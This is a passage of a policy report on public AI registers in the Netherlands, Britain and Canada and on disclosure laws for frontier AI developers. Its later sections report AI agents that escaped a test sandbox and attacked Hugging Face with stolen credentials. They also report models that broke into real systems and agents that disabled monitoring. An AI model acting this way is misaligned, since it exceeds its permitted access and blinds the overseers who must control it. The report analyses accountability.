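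The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) was the first independent check of the Dutch register's coverage. In it, 70 government organizations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used, and the register contained only 5% of them, or about 22. The 5% figure is a harsh measure, because many of the 433 were experiments or had already ended. Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that 120 were in regular use. Even if all 22 registered systems were among those 120, the register covered only about 18% of them.

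The Court of Audit also found that organizations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, because EU law sets extra conditions for high-risk ones. American agencies have the same incentive to avoid labeling their systems high-impact.

Two years later, the government's internal auditors examined the content. According to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), they read 37 entries from ten national organizations and found:

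- Administrative fields were almost always correct.
- The field for weighing advantages and disadvantages contained almost nothing but advantages.
- The field for impact assessments was empty in two thirds of entries.
- Outsiders could not follow a third of the entries.

Five of the ten organizations had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and staff weren't always sure whether the developer or the user should register a system. The sample is small for a register with about 1,500 entries, but an automated check for blanks can't replace reading the entries, because it would count a field that lists only advantages as complete.

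Nobody appears to have publicly traced a withdrawn system, a reversed decision or a remedy to the Dutch registers. In the best-known successful challenge to a Dutch government algorithm, a court ruled in 2020 that a welfare-fraud detection system violated human rights standards. That ruling predates Amsterdam's register.

### The United Kingdom

Britain began with a voluntary register and later made it mandatory. In November 2021, the government published what is now the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template public bodies could use to describe their algorithmic tools. In February 2024, it announced that central government departments would have to use the template. The requirement applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public, so most office software doesn't need a record.

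By January 2025, almost a year after the announcement, there were only 33 records, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticized the lack of progress. Das and Guha found 133 in mid-2026. This fourfold increase in about 18 months suggests that the requirement had some effect, although departments were also adopting more AI and the committee's criticism may have helped.

The share of British tools that these 133 records represent is much harder to estimate. Das and Guha compared them with 135 British records in Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection, and could confirm only six matches. Capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between two samples, would then give about 3,000 tools, but that figure isn't credible because the two sources cover different kinds of organizations and projects. The matching method itself can work, since it linked 48 of the collection's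 65 Norwegian records to Norway's own register.

The British template has a short summary for general readers and a longer part for specialists, which covers human review, staff training, appeals and risks. On paper, this is one of the better designs because it includes the questions someone affected by a decision would ask.

There is no well-known case of a department changing or dropping a tool because of its record. In August 2020, more than a year before the template existed, the Home Office abandoned a tool for sorting visa applications after campaigners challenged it in court.

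### Canada

Canada published its first government-wide register in November 2025. It listed 409 systems from 42 of more than 200 federal bodies. The government hoped it would reduce duplication and help departments work more efficiently. American officials have described their inventory in similar terms.

In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries for what each revealed about the algorithm, the organization around it, and the judgment of the staff who use it. One researcher coded the entries, and the team then settled disagreements by discussion. They did not measure how often two coders would have agreed, so their counts are stronger evidence than their interpretations of wording.

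Government employees are the intended users of 86% of the systems, but the entries seldom include information on how staff learn to interpret an output or recognize a mistake. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool ranks and flags travelers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing about how officers review its flags, so a reader can't tell whether a flag is a suggestion or automatically sends someone for extra screening.

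Entries also varied in how much they disclosed about uncertainty. Some described a tool as a pilot, with staff still comparing its results against ordinary work. Others emphasized accuracy and reliability. The entry for a system that checks identity documents described the system as working "when certain criteria are met", without listing the criteria. Many other entries did not mention possible errors.

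The form explains most of these gaps. It covers matters such as a system's name, users, data, capabilities, results and vendor, but has no field for training, human review or error rates, so a department could fill in every box without disclosing them. This is a simpler explanation than the study's, which treats the gaps as a sign of how the government wants the public to think about AI. Departments are responsible for omissions where the form did include a question, such as the 24.4% of entries that did not specify their data.

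The register also doesn't list the Chinook tool by name, although the immigration department has used it to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. Chinook may appear under another name. The department has maintained that Chinook doesn't use AI, and if that is right, Canada's register could lawfully omit it. That argument would be much weaker under the wider Dutch definition.

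Under a separate rule, Canada already had a stronger requirement that, since 2019, federal bodies that automate administrative decisions complete an impact assessment and publish the results. Das and colleagues cite researchers at Western University who found published assessments for only 4% of 303 government tools. Some of those tools may not have needed one, so 4% isn't a compliance rate, but it shows how little of this information reaches the public.

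The register is barely a year old, and no decision, withdrawal or remedy is known to have come from it. It lists several departments that have adopted or adapted CANChat, a chatbot from the broadcasting regulator. The government wanted this kind of sharing, but there is no sign that the register caused it.

### How much compulsion matters

Das and Guha found 1,507 records in the Dutch register, where registration is not required by law, and 133 in the British one, where central departments must take part. The difference is not evidence that voluntary registers work better, because the Dutch register includes municipalities and simple algorithms, while the British requirement covers a narrower set of tools in central government.

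Changes within each country are more informative. In 2022, Dutch ministers promised to make registration a legal duty. In September 2025, the interior ministry told parliament that it was too early to do so (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). Officials had concluded that legislation would slow registration and require an expensive supervisor. In the meantime, parliament had passed several motions about the register, and ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI by the end of 2025. The register grew from 675 entries to 1,000 between January and September 2025.

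This pressure had limits. The Dutch finance ministry dates the promise on high-risk algorithms to July 2023 (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025). In August 2025, the cabinet conceded that registration was still too slow for adequate oversight of high-risk uses (Privacy-Web, *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland*, 2025).

Dutch officials were probably right that a legal duty needs a supervisor. The American order was already binding when Lawrence and colleagues found many inventories missing. In all three countries, lists grew after somebody counted what was missing and kept asking about it, though the evidence doesn't separate the effect of this scrutiny from that of growing AI use.

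### Updating the entries

Dutch organizations can revise an entry at any time, and each entry shows the date of its last change. The Algorithm Register's *Polpo* (2026) entry, for example, describes a tool that monitors political debates for the municipality of Oss. The town began using the tool in January 2026 and last changed the entry that June. The American file doesn't show when an entry last changed, and readers may have to wait a year for a correction.

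A register that organizations update continuously can also lose its history. According to the Algorithm Register's *Release notes*, the Dutch web form keeps a version each time staff save a description so that they can restore an earlier one, but this doesn't by itself let the public compare versions. Das and colleagues report in their American study that the two German platforms Pelito and colleagues studied had published no requirement to update entries and kept no versions of them. OMB's yearly files are clumsy, but they let outsiders compare one year with the next.

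The Dutch register also offers suppliers' descriptions as templates that organizations can reuse when they buy the same product. This should help small municipalities, and it partly addresses the problem of unregistered purchases. But a shared template can't cover how a particular town uses the results.

### Who checks the register

The Netherlands has more official checks than most countries. The data protection authority has coordinated supervision of government algorithms since 2023, the Court of Audit asked organizations directly which systems they used instead of relying on the register, and internal auditors compared register entries with the publication standard. Each check found something that readers of the register's website could not. The Court of Audit's method is especially useful for measuring coverage because it produced a total count of systems.

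Checkers still need some way to make an organization act. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), based on reporting by the newspaper de Volkskrant, describes an algorithm that the Dutch benefits agency has used since 2022. The algorithm finds parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so the agency can offer them a personal adviser before they fall into debt. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, and the algorithm had identified most of them.

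In May 2025, the Court of Audit reported serious flaws. It worried that the agency could use what parents told their advisers for enforcement, and that colleagues who investigated abuse could read the advisers' notes. As of December 5, 2026, the agency was still using the algorithm and had not registered it. Registration would have let parents find out that the algorithm existed, but they probably would not have learned about the notes, which auditors discovered by examining how the agency worked.

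## What frontier AI developers must publish, and how much it tells

When a US agency reports using a commercial product such as Microsoft Copilot, its form contains nothing about the models the product uses or how anyone tested them. Only the companies that train the models have most of that information. Several laws now require the largest of these companies, known as frontier developers, to publish some of it. The main document is a safety framework, in which a developer describes how it will test for severe risks and respond to any it finds.

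### From voluntary promises to law

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models before release, with help from outside experts, and to report publicly on the models' abilities, limitations and suitable uses. Eight more companies joined that September. No official had the job of checking whether the companies kept these promises.

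Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris the following February. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below limits it would set itself.

The deadline seems to have prompted some developers to publish. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) found that 12 developers had published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so before Seoul, and Naver and Magic followed within two months. The other seven all published between February 3 and February 17, 2025. Sixteen companies signed in Seoul and a few joined later, so at least four had still not published a framework that Zhu could count.

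A 2024 California bill would have gone beyond publication by requiring yearly independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of a model's training computation, or 30% for repeat violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened an expert group to propose an alternative, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts. On September 29, 2025, he signed the narrower SB 53, which has no audit requirement and a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

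The law's opening section justifies it on the grounds that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all developers' reporting was consistent or sufficient (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy from a database of AI legislation). SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, so a developer that doesn't follow its own framework breaks the law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes this as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into public accountability.

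Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law sets no minimum for what a developer must promise. A company could write that it does almost nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant, or drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. The advocacy group is right, and the law may even encourage vague frameworks, because a developer that skips outside testing can face a penalty if it promised the testing, but probably not if it promised only to "consider" it.

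### What each law requires

New York and Illinois have since passed laws that closely follow California's. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers similar subjects, but developers send most of the documents to officials.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025 |
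| Who has the full duties | Developers that use over 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which EU law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Public documents | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same | Same, plus information from audits | Summaries, where necessary to manage the risk |
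| Officials only | Summaries of risks from in-house use; incident reports, usually within 15 days | Same, but incidents within 72 hours | Summaries of risks from in-house use; incident reports | Full framework; full report on each model |
| When the framework changes | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Same | Similar | Send the AI Office the update within five business days, with a changelog |
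| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The state laws set their thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, including later fine-tuning. Under SB 53, a developer that passes 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) but has revenue of $500 million or less has to publish only basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A developer with higher revenue must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

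New York's law was tougher in its original version, which IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports allowed penalties of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations. The final version requires the same frameworks and model reports as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies its shorter deadline for reporting incidents as the main remaining difference. Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services instead of to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

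Illinois adopted the independent audit requirement that California had dropped. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The bill passed the state House by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The audit duty doesn't start until January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), so nobody yet knows what the audits will reveal.

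Signing the voluntary EU code is one way for a developer to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, which is mandatory. Meta declined to sign when the code opened, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. European officials can receive much more information than the public does, while in California the public can read the same framework on a developer's website as the state sees, apart from redactions. SB 53 allows redactions for trade secrets, security and public safety, but the developer must describe and justify them and keep the redacted text for five years.

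AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 should generate evidence for later policy. They note that California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be. Without a standard, the state could collect many documents that provide little evidence.

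### How this differs from an agency inventory

The frontier laws cover only a few companies and require them to disclose information about models and procedures instead of uses. Suppose VA used a frontier model to summarize disability claims. VA's inventory entry would describe the purpose, and the developer's report would describe the model and its severe risks. Neither document would have to include how often the summaries left out a medical condition.

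The developer's report probably wouldn't help because the state laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. California's definition covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evading human control. A benefits model that treats thousands of people unfairly would normally fall outside this definition.

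Coverage is easier to check in one respect, because there are only a few large developers. But training computation is usually private, so outsiders can't always tell whether a company without a published framework is required to publish one. Britain's slavery statements have the same problem. Illinois will require large developers to file disclosure statements. California's Department of Technology must report by January 2027 on whether to change the definitions of who is covered, and must consider whether outsiders could verify who meets them.

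Developers also have some control over when they must report. SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, and lets the developer set out in its own framework how it decides that a modification is substantial. Federal agencies have similar control when they label their own systems.

### What the frameworks commit developers to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, quotations and reasons for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion.

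Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score among the 12 companies on each criterion would reach 54%, which Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who checks them) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards, and checks that they work) | 21% | 54% |
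| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest for governance, where companies could copy existing practices without waiting for new research. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably, or reserved the right to act "as appropriate". An outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken such a commitment.

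The percentages depend on a demanding benchmark. SaferAI, the nonprofit whose researchers did the scoring, had also helped to develop the standard behind the criteria. A company that scores 34% isn't necessarily managing only a third of its risks. It could have good practices that its framework leaves out, or fail to follow the ones listed there. The scores are better evidence of what outsiders can hold a company to than of how well it manages risk. They cover the frameworks as they stood in 2025, and several companies have since revised theirs.

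The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a wider range of disclosures, including training data, computing power and the effects of models after release. The average score was 40 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall came from new questions and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The companies were most secretive about training data, training computation and how people used their models. SB 53 doesn't require reports on any of these, though a separate California law requires a summary of training data.

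### Changes that developers didn't explain

Developers revise their frameworks, and a reader who sees only the latest version won't know which promises were removed. SB 53 requires developers to justify material modifications, but not to list the individual changes. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how many changes a reader could identify from the developer's own explanation.

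Zhu collected every version of the 12 frameworks that was still retrievable, and whatever each developer had published about its revisions, including changelogs, announcement posts and, often in Anthropic's case, a "redline", a copy with every edit marked. Zhu then compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies, tracing each commitment from the older version to the newer one and looking for new commitments. This produced 710 records.

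A change counted as material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm it was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Changing "will" to "may" would count, but rewording a sentence without changing its force would not.

For each material change, Zhu asked what a reader of the developer's explanation alone would learn. The change was announced if the explanation identified it and its direction, even as part of a group of changes. It was partly announced if the explanation named the commitment or its group but not how it had changed. Otherwise, it was silent. The two rates are:

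- Strict silent revision rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient silent revision rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision made 27 material changes. The company announced 14, partly announced ten, and did not announce three. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, was therefore 48% (13 of 27), and the lenient rate, which does not, was 11% (3 of 27).

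| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
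| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The other four pairs came from xAI, which published no explanation for any of them. Zhu left xAI out of both rates because there was nothing to compare the changes with. Counting its 88 material changes as unexplained would raise the strict rate from 64% to 71%.

A few cases show what these categories mean in practice:

| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later version | Developer's explanation |
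|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Continue enabling outside research and government access when it releases models | A discretionary clause about evaluation by third parties | None of the 12 changelog items mentioned it |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A danger threshold that gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | The company said it had sharpened its definitions |
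| Meta, 2026 | Don't release a model that reaches the high-risk threshold | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | The changelog stated the change |
| xAI, 2026 | Deploy only if the model is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK | General criteria for acceptable risk, with no figure | None |

Meta's change weakened a commitment but gave critics something specific to object to. DeepMind's account was less useful because the new threshold was harder to test than the old one, and a reader could easily have concluded that it was easier to test.

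Zhu also found that, of 306 material changes to existing commitments across the 12 pairs, 230 (75%) weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and counting those as material changes lowers the share to about 48%. Meta made 57 of the additions, so its revision did much more than loosen existing commitments.

Developers were less likely to fully explain weakened commitments than strengthened ones. Under the strict measure, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings lacked a full explanation, and the difference went the same way in seven of the eight revisions that came with an explanation. Under the lenient measure, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Developers seem to have mentioned both kinds of change about as often, but described the weakenings more vaguely. Zhu doesn't infer any intention to conceal them, since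 staff may be more interested in explaining new safeguards.

The most serious limitation is that Zhu and Claude models did all the coding. Zhu wrote the coding rules and had the final say on disputed records. A Claude model assisted with the first pass through all 710 records, and Claude models did the later independent runs and second coding.

Two other Claude models recoded a sample. They mostly agreed with Zhu on whether a change was material and on its direction, but agreed less on whether the developer had announced it. For the changes that needed this last decision, their agreement with Zhu was 0.59 and 0.60, where zero is chance and one is perfect. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

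The strict rate is still fairly reliable because it only fell from 67% to 64% when Zhu reexamined the disputed records. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, so the number of changes that developers didn't mention at all is much less certain. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the companies in the study. One of its two revisions had the second-lowest strict rate and the other was near the middle, which doesn't show whether the models' coding favored it. Human coders, or models from another company, would provide a better check.

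The results also depend on the unit Zhu counts. A changelog might accurately mention a section but omit several changes within it. When Zhu counted sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. A redline scores zero on both measures because it marks every edit, but readers still have to work out which edits matter. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in February 2026.

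There is no sign yet that SB 53 has made revisions easier to follow. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, and the law may not cover Naver. If the law applied to xAI and the company's June 2026 revision was a material modification, xAI had 30 days to publish a justification. Zhu found 44 material changes in that revision and no explanation.

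A developer could follow the rule with a justification that accurately describes its safeguards as more flexible but doesn't list which ones changed. Under the EU code, the AI Office could compare the versions itself, because signatories send it every update.

### Voluntary disclosure and models used in-house

Developers publish a good deal that the state laws don't require. Anthropic publishes redlines, for example, though no law requires it to. Developers often report detailed benchmark results, though SB 53 requires only summaries of their risk assessments. Some also give outside evaluators access to internal material, and some of those evaluators publish what they find.

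A company can stop these voluntary practices more easily than legally required ones, and it can also withdraw old documents. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose wording closely follows SB 53. Zhu found a changelog for its four versions, but the three earlier texts were no longer on the company's document portal, so readers couldn't check Anthropic's description of the changes. When Anthropic moved its security-audit commitments from its main safety framework into this document, its announcement of the revision didn't mention the move.

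The public learns least about models that developers use in-house. SB 53 requires a public report when a developer deploys a new model, but defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing a report on it. The company's safety framework must describe how it manages catastrophic risks from in-house use, but does not have to describe which models it uses or what they do.

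Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will publish yearly figures on safety incidents, but doesn't have to publish anything about the summaries. The public might therefore never learn that a developer had reported a serious problem with an in-house model.

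Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should disclose about models they deploy internally. They are especially concerned with models that do AI research, write code for training systems, generate training data or evaluate other models. A faulty model in one of these roles could affect its successors as well as its own work.

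OpenAI has voluntarily disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. Anthropic has also volunteered that its staff widely used a Mythos model during the later stages of the model's development. It published the model's benchmark results before releasing it and reported a fourfold average gain in staff productivity. These disclosures are useful evidence that in-house models already influence the next generation, but each company chose what to reveal.

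Charnock and colleagues propose more specific questions. Developers would report how long a model usually works without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested the model's ability to fool its monitors. A claim that experts reviewed 60% of changes in a given month would be much easier to check than a claim that the company has appropriate oversight.

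Companies have reasons to keep some of this private. Details about monitoring could help someone evade it, and news that a developer had shifted computing power to in-house research could push its rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. That seems workable for most of their questions, since a competitor would gain little from knowing what share of code changes a person had reviewed. A low share would embarrass the company, though, which may be a stronger reason not to volunteer it.

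## Checking and enforcing what frontier developers publish

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. SB 53 does not require developers to report publicly on models they use only in-house, and the public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to announce it. Four months later, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. The lawsuit is the first big test of whether anyone can hold a frontier developer accountable for what it publishes, and so far SB 53 has played little part in it.

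### An attack that SB 53 didn't cover

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in a sandbox that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, then attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they had been trying to get the answers to the test. OpenAI maintains that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

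Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given them internet access. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

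Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not think the Hugging Face attack met SB 53's threshold for reporting. The reason is probably the law's definition of a "critical safety incident". A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, but the law defines that term narrowly, and the attack fell far short of the definition.

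SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Boone reports that OpenAI later disclosed, in October, that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The provision could matter in that case, but outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI also reported the discovery to the state, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports from the public records law.

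No federal law requires such reports either, as Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) points out. In the September order, Newsom asked for recommendations on widening California's definition to include losses of control like this one. OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, had already asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the stronger bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, thinks settling for the narrower law was a mistake.

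### What the lawsuit relies on

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A coalition of 15 other states was also pressing the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

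Bonta sued on November 16. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance statute, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. It does not cite SB 53. The California Attorney General's announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), likewise emphasizes missing safeguards and misleading the public, not a failure to file a document.

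SB 53 could still come into the case indirectly, because California lawyers can use the ban on "unlawful" practices to enforce other statutes. But the two laws in the caption are much older than SB 53 and apply to all kinds of businesses. Neither requires Bonta to show that the attack was a critical safety incident.

OpenAI's public statements are still central to the case. Bonta alleges that the company made misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. He also uses OpenAI's own reports, including the October disclosure about disabled monitoring and a November research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. The complaint's introduction accuses OpenAI of breaking "its own internal policies", which is a different charge from breaking the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish and follow.

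According to Xinhua, Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. A similar comparison, between an internal list and a public one, exposed gaps in what ICE had published about its AI tools. If OpenAI's two counts cover the same kind of event, the public knew of at most about a third of its incidents. But OpenAI may have counted minor escapes for the investigators that it wouldn't normally call incidents, or may have discovered some of them later.

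OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that act against the company's instructions or goals, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta, however, alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

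Pusateri is right that other labs had similar incidents, but that is a weak defense against the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. The dispute over the subpoenas is harder to judge from outside, and no court has ruled on either point.

The penalties may be small. Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000. A court could instead count the people OpenAI misled, which would produce a far larger sum. Bonta also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations, and those remedies probably worry OpenAI more.

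OpenAI's reports on its own failures became evidence against it in the suit, so another developer's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to publish less. New York City's hiring law gave employers a similar reason to stay silent. Bonta's use of the 80 incidents gives developers a reason to publish more, since a company that keeps incidents private may later have to explain the gap between its public and private counts. But that reason holds only if investigators ask for the private count.

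### A complaint based on a published framework

The clearest attempt to hold a developer to its SB 53 framework came earlier, in February. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said the model had reached that risk level but OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place.

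OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the model's safety report.

SB 53 worked up to a point here. The watchdog could compare a promise in one public document with a description in another and make a specific accusation, and OpenAI had to respond, at least in the press. But the accusation depended on the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written and could reinterpret, and no SB 53 penalty over it is publicly known. Five months later, OpenAI models with strong hacking skills escaped their controls. The escape showed that the safeguards in dispute concerned a real danger, though not that the Midas Project had read the framework correctly, since the July models were in testing and the February complaint was about a release.

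### Assessors inside the companies

An assessor with access to a company's internal data can check whether its public documents are accurate, while a watchdog that reads only those documents can find only contradictions between them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made this kind of check at Anthropic in the fall of 2026.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October the company gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

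METR (2026) then estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, it found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

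The finding matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall pace, not on what it had observed from current models.

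This is the best example so far of a frontier developer's published statement going through all the steps of accountability. Anthropic made a claim about itself, an outsider with the right data publicly disagreed, and Anthropic soon revised its position. METR may not have caused the change, since Anthropic may already have been preparing the filing and gave a different reason for the revision. The type of document may also have mattered. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a share offering, so a company has a stronger reason to be careful there than in a safety report. Financial filings also drew the stronger reaction in the mine-safety study.

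Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. This is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would be valuable to a competitor. But without the evidence, other researchers can't check METR's estimate and have to rely on its judgment. The redaction also shows that limiting developers to "narrow" redactions guarantees little, because a few short deletions can remove the most important parts of a report. METR did at least disclose what kind of evidence was missing.

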